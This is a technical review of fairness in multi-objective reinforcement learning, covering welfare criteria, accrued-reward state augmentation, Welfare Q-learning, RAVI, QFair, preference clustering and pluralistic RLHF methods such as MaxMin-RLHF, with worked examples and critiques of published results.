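To maximise expected welfare, an agent may need to know who has already benefited in the current run. Suppose the repair crew serves only districts 1 and 2, W is the product, and a run has two steps. At the first step, a fault occurs in district 1 or district 2 with equal probability, and the crew repairs it. The crew then returns to its depot and can make one more repair in either district.

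| Choice at step two | If district 1 had the first repair | If district 2 had the first repair | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always district 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| Always district 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | 0.5 |
| The district without a repair | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |

The crew is at the same depot in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the current state cannot score more than 0.5, even if it randomizes or also uses the step number. But under the welfare of expected returns, a policy that randomizes evenly at the second step would be enough, because its value vector is (1, 1).

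Fan and colleagues extend this example to n stakeholders. One stakeholder, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1, and the agent then gives 1 to every stakeholder except one it chooses. If it leaves out the stakeholder who already has 1, everyone ends up with 1. Otherwise, someone ends up with nothing and Nash welfare is 0. A policy without memory leaves out the right stakeholder with probability 1/n, so with ten stakeholders its expected Nash welfare is 0.1, compared with 1 for a policy with memory.

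### Adding the accrued reward to the state

The remedy is to add **g**, the reward vector accrued so far in the current run, to the state. In the enlarged process, the agent is in state (s, **g**) and receives no reward until the end of the run, when it receives W(**g**). This is an ordinary MDP with a single reward, and its expected return is the expected welfare. The Bellman equation therefore applies again, and some deterministic policy is optimal. *It's a matter of timescale* points out more generally that memory can always be encoded into the state space.

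Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, write the equation as follows. Let V(s, **g**, t) be the highest expected welfare that the agent can achieve from state s with accrued reward **g** and t steps left. Without discounting,

V(s, **g**, 0) = W(**g**)

V(s, **g**, t) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′, **g** + **R**(s, a), t − 1)

At the depot with **g** = (1, 0), the crew compares W(2, 0) = 0 with W(1, 1) = 1 and goes to district 2. With **g** = (0, 1), it goes to district 1.

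Under expected welfare, the best action in one state does not depend on what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. *AETDICE* (2026) identifies that dependence as a main difficulty in optimizing the welfare of expected returns.

The enlarged state has a practical drawback, which *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) states in its title. An ordinary agent no longer needs rewards once it stops learning, but an agent whose policy depends on **g** must keep measuring them. The crew can do this easily by counting its repairs, but it is harder if the rewards are residents' ratings, which somebody has to keep collecting.

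The paper notes an exception for processes in which the agent always has the same accrued reward when it reaches a given state. An example from Peng and colleagues nearly fits this exception. A taxi starts in neighbourhood A with three steps left. It can complete three rides in A, two in B, or one in each, for returns of (3, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1). To achieve (1, 1), it completes a ride in A, drives to B and completes a ride there. It has to act differently at its first and second steps in A, but because nothing is random, it can choose the right action by counting steps. The planner may still need the accrued reward to find this plan.

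The enlarged state space grows quickly with the number of stakeholders. If the crew can complete at most 40 repairs a month, the number of possible accrued reward vectors is:

| Districts | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accrued reward vectors | 41 | 12,341 | 1,221,759 | about 10.3 billion |

Each of these can occur with many crew positions and many sets of open faults. If rewards are fractional or discounted, there may be almost as many vectors as histories.

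### Handing out indivisible goods

Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can avoid this difficulty for Nash welfare in general, unless P = NP. They start from the known problem of dividing m indivisible goods among n people to maximise Nash welfare. Person i values good j at u_ij, and each person's utility is the total value of the goods they get.

They turn this allocation problem into a decision process with one state for each good. In state j, the agent chooses who gets good j. If it chooses person i, entry i of the reward vector is u_ij and the other entries are 0. The process then moves to the next good and ends after the last one.

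Each run hands out all the goods, and its return vector contains exactly the utilities that people get from that division. An algorithm that found a nearly optimal policy would therefore also find a nearly optimal division. Randomising does not help, because at least one run of a random policy is as good as the policy's average. Euiwoong Lee proved in 2017 that the division problem is APX-hard, so for some constant μ above 1, finding a division within a factor μ of the best is NP-hard. Finding a policy within that factor is therefore also NP-hard, even though the process is deterministic and has only m states.

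The welfare of expected returns is tractable for the same process because a probability works like a fraction of a good. If two people each have probability ½ of getting a painting, each person's expected return rises by half its value, so the problem becomes one of dividing goods that can be split. This does not work for expected welfare, because welfare is calculated for each run before averaging, and in each run one of the two people does not get the painting.

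In the proof, the number of people can grow with the number of goods, so the proof does not settle whether good approximations are possible for two or three stakeholders.

### Welfare Q-learning

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action. The entry estimates the future reward after taking action a in state s, and the agent corrects it after every step. In Welfare Q-learning, which Fan and colleagues propose for expected welfare, each entry is a vector **Q**(s, a) with one estimate per stakeholder. The algorithm works like this:

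1. At the start of a run, set the accrued reward **g** to zero and the step count c to 0.
2. In state s, take a random action with a small probability ε. Otherwise, take the action with the highest W(**g** + γᶜ**Q**(s, a)).
3. Observe the reward **r** and the next state s′.
4. Find the action a* with the highest W(γ**Q**(s′, a*)).
5. Replace **Q**(s, a) with **Q**(s, a) + α(**r** + γ**Q**(s′, a*) − **Q**(s, a)), where α is the learning rate.
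6. Add γᶜ**r** to **g** and 1 to c, then return to line 2 with s′ as the current state.

The entries have to be vectors because the agent must calculate the welfare of past and future rewards combined, which it cannot do from their separate welfare scores. In line 2, γᶜ discounts the estimates to the start of the run, because the accrued reward is already discounted to that point.

The table stores one number for each combination of state, action and stakeholder, with no separate entries for different accrued rewards. This saves a great deal of memory but makes the algorithm inconsistent, because line 2 takes the accrued reward into account and line 4 ignores it.

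For example, in the earlier two-step problem, the agent receives (6, 0) and then chooses between (0, 6) and (3, 3). Suppose that W is the product and that the agent can instead end the run at the first step with (5.5, 5.5). Line 4 picks (3, 3) because it leaves out the (6, 0) from the first step, so the table's estimate for continuing is (9, 3), with a product of 27. The agent therefore ends the run at once, for a product of 30.25. If it had continued, line 2 would have chosen (0, 6), for a total of (6, 6) and a product of 36.

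Random outcomes cause another problem, because the table stores average returns. An action that leads to (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability has the estimate (5, 5), which beats a guaranteed (4, 4), even though the welfare of every run would be 0. For the rest of the run, line 2 therefore compares actions by the welfare of their expected returns, not by their expected welfare.

### The convergence theorem

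Fan and colleagues state that the table converges for any welfare function if γ is below 1, but they do not claim that the resulting policy is optimal. They interpret each entry's limit as what the agent would receive if it took that action and then chose later actions by the welfare of future rewards alone. They treat this as a lower estimate of what is achievable.

Even the proof of the weaker claim has a gap. It relies on an update of the whole table being a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two tables to at most γ times what it was. Repeated updates would then lead to a single table that further updates leave unchanged. This works in ordinary Q-learning because a small change in the estimates makes only a small change in the highest one. But when the entries are vectors, a small change can alter which action has the highest welfare and so replace one vector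 with a very different one. For example, if two actions have estimates of (9.01, 1) and (1, 9), the first has the higher product, but if the estimates are (9, 1) and (1, 9.01), the second does. The proof wrongly treats the action with the highest welfare as if it were also best for each stakeholder separately.

The error matters even in a process with one state. One action gives (1, 0), the other gives (0, 1), and γ is 0.9. Suppose a table of estimates is stable, meaning that updates leave it unchanged, and line 4 always picks the first action. The estimate for that action is then (10, 0), and the estimate for the second is (0, 1) + 0.9 · (10, 0) = (9, 1). Every W that meets the transfer principle ranks (9, 1) above (10, 0), so line 4 would pick the second action, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out a stable table for which line 4 always picks the second action.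 No stable table exists, therefore, and with a constant learning rate the estimates never settle.

*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) proves convergence for linear preferences, and Fan and colleagues borrow a fixed-point theorem from it. The counterexample does not affect that result, since a weighted sum violates the strict transfer principle. It also does not show that Welfare Q-learning performs badly. In the one-state process, the accrued reward in line 2 can still lead the agent to help whoever is behind, even while the estimates fluctuate.

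### Welfare Q-learning in practice

In their taxi and resource-collecting simulations, Fan and colleagues compared the algorithm with three alternatives, using Nash welfare and averaging over 50 runs:

- a weighted sum of the objectives, with the weights that gave the highest Nash welfare;
- the same table of estimates, but with the accrued reward left out of the choice of action;
- a mixture that follows the best policy for one objective for a fixed number of steps, then switches to the next.

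Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare in both simulations. In the taxi simulation, the taxi using a weighted sum delivered the most passengers but had the lowest Nash welfare, because no set of weights led it to serve every route. Leaving out the accrued reward lowered both Nash welfare and the total, because a taxi without memory has to drive a long loop through all the routes and can't serve a single route several times before moving on, as one with memory can.

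The mixture came close in the taxi simulation, but only after a search for the best switching interval, which was 227 steps. It did worse in the resource-collection task, where an agent that pursues only gold for a while walks past nearby gems and swords.

Fan and colleagues also rescaled one objective in the resource simulation. With equal rewards, the weighted-sum agent neglected swords. When they raised the reward for a sword to 50, it collected swords and ignored gems instead. The Nash agent collected roughly the same mixture in both cases. It learned more slowly as the number of taxi routes grew, and the researchers leave open whether every algorithm for non-linear welfare has this problem.

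### Reward-Aware Value Iteration

Peng and colleagues make the enlarged process finite by rounding the accrued reward. Their algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), rounds each entry down to a multiple of α, here the spacing of a grid. It then solves the Bellman equation for every combination of state, rounded accrued reward and number of steps left, working backwards from the end of the run. The algorithm requires known transition probabilities.

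For a run of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, there are about H/α possible values for each stakeholder, and so (H/α)ⁿ grid points. With S states and A actions, the running time is of the order of

S² · A · (H/α)ⁿ

This is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the number of stakeholders.

The grid must be fine enough that rounding hardly affects welfare. Peng and colleagues assume that W is uniformly continuous, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that W changes by less than ε whenever the stakeholders' utilities change by less than δ in total. Each rounding lowers an entry by less than α, so after H steps the n entries have been lowered by less than nHα in total. Setting α = δ/(nH) keeps this error below δ. The policy's expected welfare is then within ε of the best possible, and the running time is on the order of S² · A · (nH²/δ)ⁿ.

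The required spacing depends heavily on W. The minimum never changes by more than the total change in utilities, so δ = ε is enough. The same holds for the sum of log(uᵢ + 1), a smoothed version of Nash welfare, though Peng and colleagues use a more cautious δ of ε/n in their example. The sum of log(uᵢ) is not smooth near zero. The geometric mean is smooth over a bounded range, but it can require very fine spacing. If two districts have 40 repairs each and the third has none, giving the third 0.0000006 of a repair raises the geometric mean by about 0.1.

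Even with a favourable W, the guarantee requires a huge grid. For three districts, 40 steps and ε = 0.1, taking the minimum as W requires a spacing of about 0.0008, or around 110 trillion grid points. But the crew's rewards are whole numbers and there is no discounting, so a spacing of 1 involves no rounding and needs at most 41³ = 68,921 points. The worst-case bound is therefore a poor guide to the grid size such problems need. RAVI also suits parallel computing, and it ran about 560 times faster on a graphics processor than on an ordinary processor.

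The guarantee allows random transitions but assumes that a given action in a given state always yields the same reward. *Nonlinear Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Provable Guarantees* (Peng and Fain, 2023), an earlier version of the work, explains that knowing the average of a random reward is enough for a weighted sum but not for a non-linear W.

If the transition probabilities are unknown, a second algorithm learns them. In unfamiliar states, it takes the action it has used least. Once it has estimated part of the process well, it runs RAVI on that part and stops if the resulting welfare is close enough to the optimal welfare, which must be supplied as an input. Otherwise, it tries to reach an unfamiliar state. The number of steps is again exponential only in the number of objectives. Peng and colleagues did not test this algorithm, because their simulations contain no randomness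 and so leave little to learn.

The RAVI experiment used a taxi in a 15 × 15 grid, with 100 steps per run and a spacing of 1. The table shows Nash welfare for different numbers of routes. The last two columns are for mixtures that divide the run equally among the best policies for each route. In one, the agent learns these policies, and in the other it calculates them from the known transitions.

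| Routes | RAVI | Welfare Q-learning | Weighted sum | Mixture, learned | Mixture, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 5.34 | 0 | 5.14 | 6.41 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 2.80 | 0 | 3.25 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 0 | 0.58 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RAVI does much better than Welfare Q-learning, but RAVI is given the transitions, while Welfare Q-learning has to learn from experience. The weighted sum used equal weights here, so its zeros are weaker evidence against it than the earlier result with tuned weights.

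RAVI had the highest average in 19 of the 22 comparisons across all the tests, which also covered other welfare functions and a game of collecting resources while avoiding enemies. The exceptions are puzzling. With two routes, RAVI achieved a minimum of 3, while the calculated mixture averaged 4.07. When RAVI maximised the p-mean with p = −10, it scored 5.28. For two stakeholders, that p-mean is at most 1.07 times the minimum, so the worse-served route must have averaged at least 4.9 deliveries. If both tests used the same grid, RAVI failed to find a policy with a much higher minimum. Rounding should not be the reason, since the scores fit a reward of 1 per delivery.

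### Adjusting a finished policy

The methods so far compute a policy from scratch. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* starts instead from a policy trained to maximise total reward and changes its action probabilities while it is in use. The method, called QFair, has three requirements:

- The designer can read the base policy's probabilities (or estimated values) for each action.
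- The agent can observe the separate entries of the reward vector after deployment.
- The designer can first collect data by running the base policy with occasional random actions.

From these data, a neural network called a critic learns to predict how much each action will raise welfare by the end of the run if the base policy makes all the later choices. Its inputs are the state and the accrued reward. The training reward for a step is the resulting rise in welfare, W(**g** + **r**) − W(**g**). If Q(s, **g**, a) is the critic's prediction, the adjusted policy is

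π′(a | s, **g**) = π(a | s) · exp(Q(s, **g**, a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small β gives the critic more influence. The formula is the best solution to a simplified problem that limits how far the new probabilities may move from the old ones.

Suppose the base policy sends the crew to district 1 with probability 0.8 and to district 3 with probability 0.2, and the critic predicts welfare gains of 1 and 3, respectively. The probability of going to district 3 rises to 0.65 with β = 1, but only to 0.29 with β = 4.

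An action that the base policy never takes keeps a probability of zero. The critic predicts welfare as if the base policy resumes after the current step, so the formula makes one round of improvement and does not find the best policy overall. In practice, the method also rescales the critic's predictions in each state to mean 0 and variance 1. With two actions, the critic then has the same influence whether their predicted welfare differs by 0.01 or by 100, whereas in the original formula a larger difference has more influence.

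### Which criterion QFair optimises

The paper says that QFair optimises the welfare of expected returns. But its own enlarged process has expected welfare as its objective. If **g**₀, **g**₁, …, **g**_H are the accrued rewards during a run, the training rewards add up to

(W(**g**₁) − W(**g**₀)) + … + (W(**g**_H) − W(**g**_(H−1))) = W(**g**_H) − W(**0**)

because all the intermediate terms cancel. The average over runs is E[W(**G**)] − W(**0**), where **G** is the return vector. The paper's theorem derives this expression correctly, then treats it as equivalent to W(E[**G**]).

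In the earlier choice between (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), with Gini weights of (2/3, 1/3), a perfect critic predicts a welfare of 3.33 for each of the first two actions and 4 for the third. If the base policy gives every action some probability, QFair chooses the third more often as β shrinks. That action maximises expected welfare, but a coin toss between the first two has expected returns of (5, 5), so its welfare of expected returns is higher, at 5 instead of 4.

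For Gini welfare, expected welfare equals the welfare of expected returns if the stakeholders' order from worst-off to best-off is the same in every run. Otherwise, expected welfare is still a lower bound on the welfare of expected returns, so raising it raises the minimum that the policy guarantees.

The evaluation averages the return vectors of 100 runs and applies Gini welfare to the average. This measures the welfare of expected returns rather than expected welfare, so a policy can score high even if individual runs are unfair.

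The experiments cover three simulations. In one, with sea otters and abalone as the two objectives, the adjusted policies had the lowest inequality and the highest minimum population, even compared with policies trained directly for Gini welfare. The other two involve collecting four crops and three kinds of resource. The table gives the total reward, followed by the reward for the most neglected objective, for three standard learning algorithms:

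| | Base policy | With QFair | Trained for Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, PPO | 700 / 0.01 | 804 / 0.03 | 483 / 52.12 |
| Crops, A2C | 600 / 0.01 | 695 / 0.02 | 614 / 0.00 |
| Crops, DQN | 530 / 0.09 | 639 / 0.22 | 619 / 0.05 |
| Resources, PPO | 290 / 0.03 | 296 / 0.22 | 280 / 57.05 |
| Resources, A2C | 281 / 0.18 | 269 / 0.33 | 257 / 2.79 |
| Resources, DQN | 286 / 0.31 | 287 / 0.25 | 286 / 0.24 |

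QFair reduced overall inequality in all six cases and usually kept or raised the total, but the most neglected objective still received almost nothing. Training PPO directly for Gini welfare raised that objective to more than 50 in both simulations, although A2C and DQN gained little from the same training. One likely reason QFair helped that objective so little is that the base policies rarely take the actions needed to reach a neglected crop or resource. Collecting it may take a long series of such actions, but the critic evaluates each one as if the base policy will resume at the next step.

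## When there are too many stakeholders for one objective each

The repair crew's three districts may contain thousands of households. If each household had its own objective, the reward vector would have thousands of entries. Vamplew and colleagues point out that most methods for multi-objective reinforcement learning are efficient only for a few objectives, and that most published work uses two to four. Even an agent with an objective for each of the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's theory would be well outside this range.

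Pareto dominance rules out fewer policies as the number of objectives grows. If two policies have random, independent utilities, the probability that one dominates the other is 25 per cent with three stakeholders but only 0.2 per cent with ten, so a Pareto coverage set barely narrows the choice. Searching over weighted sums also becomes harder. If every weight is a multiple of one tenth, there are 66 ways to divide a total weight of 1 among three objectives and 92,378 ways to divide it among ten.

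Fixing W in advance removes the need for a coverage set, but RAVI's running time and the regret bounds for Nash welfare still grow exponentially with n. The linear program for the minimum scales better because it needs only one extra constraint per stakeholder. A planner that knew the reward functions of a thousand households could solve it for all of them. Learning those functions is often harder, since each household provides little data.

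Vamplew and colleagues suggest that large numbers of objectives may require fundamentally different methods. They give the example of weight interpolation, in which developers fine-tune one copy of a pre-trained model for each objective and then take a weighted average of the copies' parameters. This avoids training a model for every possible trade-off, but with one objective per household, developers would still need thousands of copies.

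### Welfare functions in a large population

A welfare function that works well for three stakeholders may behave differently with a thousand. The minimum depends only on the lowest utility, which is more likely to be an outlier or an estimation error in a larger population. In the second row of the table, every household's true utility is 8, and the agent's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. In the third row, each household has a 1 per cent chance of a utility of zero.

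| Households | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate, on average | 7.15 | 6.46 | 5.49 | 4.76 |
| Probability that the product is zero | 3% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

An agent that maximises the lowest estimate would concentrate on whichever household it had underestimated most. If it maximises the product instead, a single household with no repairs makes all policies look equally bad.

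When all utilities are above zero, Nash welfare has the opposite problem of giving each person very little influence. Suppose 1,000 people have a utility of 10 each. Cutting one person's utility to 0.01 divides the product by 1,000, but raising everyone else's from 10 to 10.07 more than makes up for it.

A sum can hide losses to a whole group. If a policy takes 10 from each of 20 people and gives 0.25 to each of the other 980, the total rises by 45. Generalised Gini welfare can prevent this, but its effect depends on how the designer extends the weights to a larger population. If each weight is half the one before, as in the experiments by Siddique and colleagues, the ten worst-off people get 99.9 per cent of the total weight, however many others there are. With the Gini index's weights, the worst-off 100 of 1,000 people get 19 per cent.

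### Replacing people with groups

The usual remedy is to give each group one objective, the average utility of its members. This can hide inequality within a group. Two people with utilities of 10 and 0 have the same average as two people with 5 each, so no welfare function of the group averages can distinguish the two cases. For any symmetric, concave welfare function W, replacing people's utilities with their group's average never lowers welfare, so the averages can make a policy look fairer than it is. Only the sum is unaffected, provided that each group's average is weighted by its size.

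With p-means, the designer can group people more carefully by calculating the p-mean within each group and then combining the groups' scores with a weighted p-mean, using each group's share of the population as its weight. The result is exactly the p-mean over all individuals. Under Nash welfare, for example, a group with utilities of 9 and 1 scores 3, while one with 5 and 5 scores 5. The designer therefore needs to know how utilities vary within each group, not just their average. Generalised Gini welfare can't be split up this way, because a person's weight depends on their rank in the whole population.

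The choice of groups also matters. Suppose households A and B are in district 1, and C and D are in district 2. A and C need repairs in the evening, and B and D need them in the morning. If the crew works only evenings, A and C each get a utility of 10, and B and D get 0. Both districts average 5, so the policy looks equal when households are grouped by district. Grouping by repair time gives averages of 10 and 0, which reveals the conflict between evening and morning households.

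Clustering by preference also has drawbacks. People's comparisons between policies show what they want but maybe not how badly they need it. A household that loses power every week and one that loses it once a year could both prefer evening repairs and end up in the same cluster. An algorithm also needs each person's comparisons before it can assign them to a cluster, whereas their district is already known. And if a policy neglects older people in every cluster, the clusters' averages will not show it. A designer can therefore use clusters to set the objectives, then check the result for each demographic group.

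### Learning a society's value systems

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* combines clustering by preference with objectives that represent values. Its algorithm, SVSL-P, learns one reward vector for the whole society and a set of weights for each cluster.

The data consist of comparisons between pairs of runs. Each person judges which run does better on each value and which they prefer overall. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links these answers to rewards. If R(τ) is the total reward of run τ, the probability that someone prefers τ to τ′ is

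exp(R(τ)) / ( exp(R(τ)) + exp(R(τ′)) )

A run with a slightly higher reward therefore wins slightly more than half of its comparisons. R is the value's entry in the reward vector when a judgment is about one value, and the weighted sum for the person's cluster when the judgment is overall.

SVSL-P first fits the rewards, weights and clusters to an initial set of comparisons. It then repeats these steps:

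1. Choose one cluster's weights at random, act according to the current policy for them and store the experience.
2. At regular intervals, ask a random selection of people to compare runs taken from that experience.
3. Move each person to the cluster whose weights best predict their overall judgments.
4. Adjust the reward vector and the weights to fit the comparisons.
5. Improve a single policy that takes the weights as an input.

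The new comparisons in step 2 matter because the learned policies may behave differently from the initial runs. Rewards that fit the initial runs can be inaccurate for behaviour that nobody has judged yet.

In the first of two simulations, firefighters balance professionalism against saving lives at any cost, and the society has 15 simulated people with five different sets of weights among them. In the second, a car balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort, and the society has 28 people with 14 sets of weights. The table compares SVSL-P with PbMORL, an existing method that does not form clusters, so the researchers assigned people to evenly spaced sets of weights after PbMORL had learned its rewards. The figures are the percentages of test judgments that the learned rewards reproduced, averaged over ten training runs.

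| | Overall judgments | Judgments about single values |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, SVSL-P | 96.8 | 95.1 to 96.7 |
| Firefighters, PbMORL | 92.2 | 86.3 to 92.0 |
| Car, SVSL-P | 90.8 | 74.8 to 88.6 |
| Car, PbMORL | 89.0 | 64.9 to 88.4 |

SVSL-P found four or five clusters of firefighters, close to the true number, and four to six clusters in the car simulation. The policies for its clusters also came closer to the best achievable ones, though in the car simulation the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs.

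The overall scores are averages over people, so they can hide a person the clusters represent badly. If 92 per cent of judgments were reproduced for each of 27 of the 28 people in the car simulation, and only 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, for the other, the average would still be 90.5 per cent.

The paper acknowledges that results varied between training runs, that some clusters with different weights led to the same policy, and that the method requires too many comparisons from people to be practical. The method also assumes that people largely agree on what each value means and differ only in how much it matters to them. This may be reasonable for comfort in a car, but less so for fairness or respect. The experiments used at most 28 simulated people, so they do not test how well the method works for a large public.

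### Training language models as a one-step problem

The largest collections of human comparisons come from training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

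Most such training combines everyone's comparisons in one reward model. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this reward model learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much data each group contributed. Suppose 80 per cent of the comparisons come from people who prefer response A to response B with probability 0.9, and the rest from people who prefer B with probability 0.9. The pooled probability of preferring A is 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.74. The reward model therefore gives A the higher reward, and further training pushes the language model towards A for everyone.

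*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this an implicit aggregation rule and notes that the contractors who supply the comparisons may not be representative of society. Giving each person or cluster a separate reward model makes it possible to choose the rule openly. Each model's output is one entry of the reward vector, and W combines the entries.

This is simpler than directing the repair crew because most RLHF is a one-step problem. The prompt is the state, the complete response is the action, and the run ends once the reward models have scored the response. There is no accrued reward to track, so expected welfare is the same as per-step welfare. As with the jury that Sorensen and colleagues describe, the developers can use the welfare of each response as an ordinary reward, even if W is non-linear. This holds even though the language model writes one word at a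 time, because its input includes the words already written and the reward arrives only at the end.

Accrued reward matters again if W applies to a whole conversation or to a series of tasks. Someone the first answer served badly might then have a stronger claim on the second. A language model often has the earlier exchanges in its context, so in principle it can infer who has already benefited.

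The choice between expected welfare and the welfare of expected returns still matters in the one-step setting. If three responses had the rewards from the earlier example, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), taking the minimum for each response would favour the third, while taking the minimum of the average rewards would favour a coin toss between the first two.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, applies the minimum to average rewards. It first sorts people into a fixed number of clusters, each with its own reward model. To do this, it assigns each person to the model that best predicts their comparisons, retrains each model on the comparisons from the people assigned to it, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. Then, at each update of the language model, it finds the cluster with the lowest average reward under the current policy and improves the policy for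 that cluster.

A cluster of ten people counts as much as a cluster of ten thousand. This protects minorities, but it also makes the outcome sensitive to how many clusters the designer allows. A few people with unusual views may have much more influence in a cluster of their own than as part of a large one.

The method also needs rewards to be comparable across clusters. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to all of one cluster's rewards leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. But that cluster may then no longer have the lowest reward, in which case the language model will be trained for a different cluster.

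In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80 per cent of the comparisons favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20 per cent favoured short ones. With a single reward model, GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews that were too long for the minority. With MaxMin-RLHF, it wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This shows that the method can find a response that suits both groups when one exists, but these two preferences were easy to satisfy together.

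A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 in place of human annotators. GPT-4 followed instructions that described the preferences of two groups of simulated users. Chakraborty and colleagues first trained single reward models on data with different proportions of the two groups. The table shows how often each model predicted their preferences correctly:

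| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a ratio of 2:1, the minority's accuracy was already slightly worse than guessing. With two reward models instead, trained on 60 users, the algorithm placed every user in the right cluster within four rounds.

They then trained language models and asked GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The next table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won, for three pairs of groups. The second figure in each cell is for the minority group in the 10:1 data.

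| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The minority did 10 to 15 percentage points better under MaxMin-RLHF than under a single reward trained on 10:1 data, and the majority did no worse. But the 60 users for MaxMin-RLHF were split evenly between the two groups, so a single reward trained on 1:1 data is the fairer comparison. There, the same group gained only 2 to 8 points, and with 50 prompts, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Much of the larger gain seems to come from balanced data, though balancing it requires knowing who belongs to which group.

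Chakraborty and colleagues call their theorem about single reward models an impossibility result. It proves that a small group with distinctive preferences must get less from a model trained on the average reward than from one trained for that group alone. But if groups want different things, no single language model can be best for all of them, so MaxMin-RLHF can change who bears the loss but cannot remove it.

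### One reward function per person

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from an MDP with N reward functions, one for each person who provides comparisons. Learning each function separately would take too much data, so the paper, like *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, treats each one as a weighted sum of k shared features, with k weights per person.

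Sharing features can greatly reduce the number of parameters to learn. Suppose a language model represents each response by 4,096 numbers, and each shared feature is a weighted sum of these. Learning separate weights for 1,000 people would require about 4.1 million parameters. Using ten shared features would require 4,096 · 10 parameters for the features and 1,000 · 10 for the people, or about 51,000 in total. Each person must still provide enough comparisons to estimate their own ten weights. Park and colleagues prove that, however many other people take part, the error for an individual cannot in general shrink faster than √(k/m), where k is the number of shared features and m is the number of comparisons from that person.

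When individuals provide too little data, one proposal is to cluster them and train a reward model for each cluster. More clusters allow a closer fit to each person's preferences but leave less data for each model. The proposal's theorem includes an error term for each effect, so the best number of clusters depends on how much data there is and how much people differ.

To train a single language model for everyone, they combine the rewards with

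W_α(**r**) = (1/α) · log( (exp(αr₁) + … + exp(αr_N)) / N )

The formula approaches the average as α approaches 0, and the minimum as α falls towards −∞. For the repair crew's value vectors, π₁ is best at α = 0, π₂ at α = −0.1 and π₃ at α = −1. Unlike the p-means, this function accepts negative rewards, which reward models often produce.

Park and colleagues support this family with six axioms. Five are the same as for the p-means: monotonicity, symmetry, continuity, independence of unconcerned agents and the transfer principle. The sixth, translation independence, replaces independence of common scale and requires that adding the same number to everyone's rewards should not change the ranking. (They also allow α to be positive, up to the limit where W returns the highest reward. With a positive α, however, taking from the worse-off to give to the better-off raises W, which violates the transfer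 principle.)

Translation independence does not cover adding a different constant to each person's rewards, even though comparisons leave these constants undetermined. With α = −1, adding 3 to one person's rewards divides their term in the formula by about 20, so they have much less influence on the choice. Park and colleagues partly address this in one theorem by assuming that everyone's rewards have the same lower bound. They also discuss a parallel paper by Zhong and colleagues, which uses a version of Nash welfare that subtracts each person's lowest reward and maximises the product of the gains. The constants and units of each person's rewards then no longer affect the choice.

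Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, the method applies W to each response before averaging. In the example with rewards of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), a strongly negative α would therefore favour the response worth (4, 4).

Park and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using 5,373 comparisons from each of the five workers who had made the most. Personal and clustered reward models predicted the workers' choices better than a single model did. For the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.006).

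The result shows that real people's preferences differ enough for separate models to help, but few members of the public would make 5,000 comparisons. The evidence for aggregation is weaker. The three rewards in the aggregation experiment measured a summary's accuracy, coverage and coherence, so they represented criteria rather than people. Park and colleagues published sample summaries for five values of α but did not measure how well aggregation served anyone.

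### One voice among many

Park and colleagues also show how one person can control the outcome of the minimum rule. In their example, people state how strongly they favour each of two answers. The rule takes the lowest number for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. One person's true opinion is (0.6, 0.4), and everyone else's is (0.2, 0.8). If everyone reports honestly, the minimums are 0.2 and 0.4, so the collective opinion is (1/3, 2/3). If the first person instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the minimums are 0.2 and 2/15, and the collective opinion becomes (0.6, 0.4), which matches that person's true opinion.

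The lie works no matter how many people hold the other view. If the rule averaged 1,000 opinions, the same lie would move the result by less than 0.0003.

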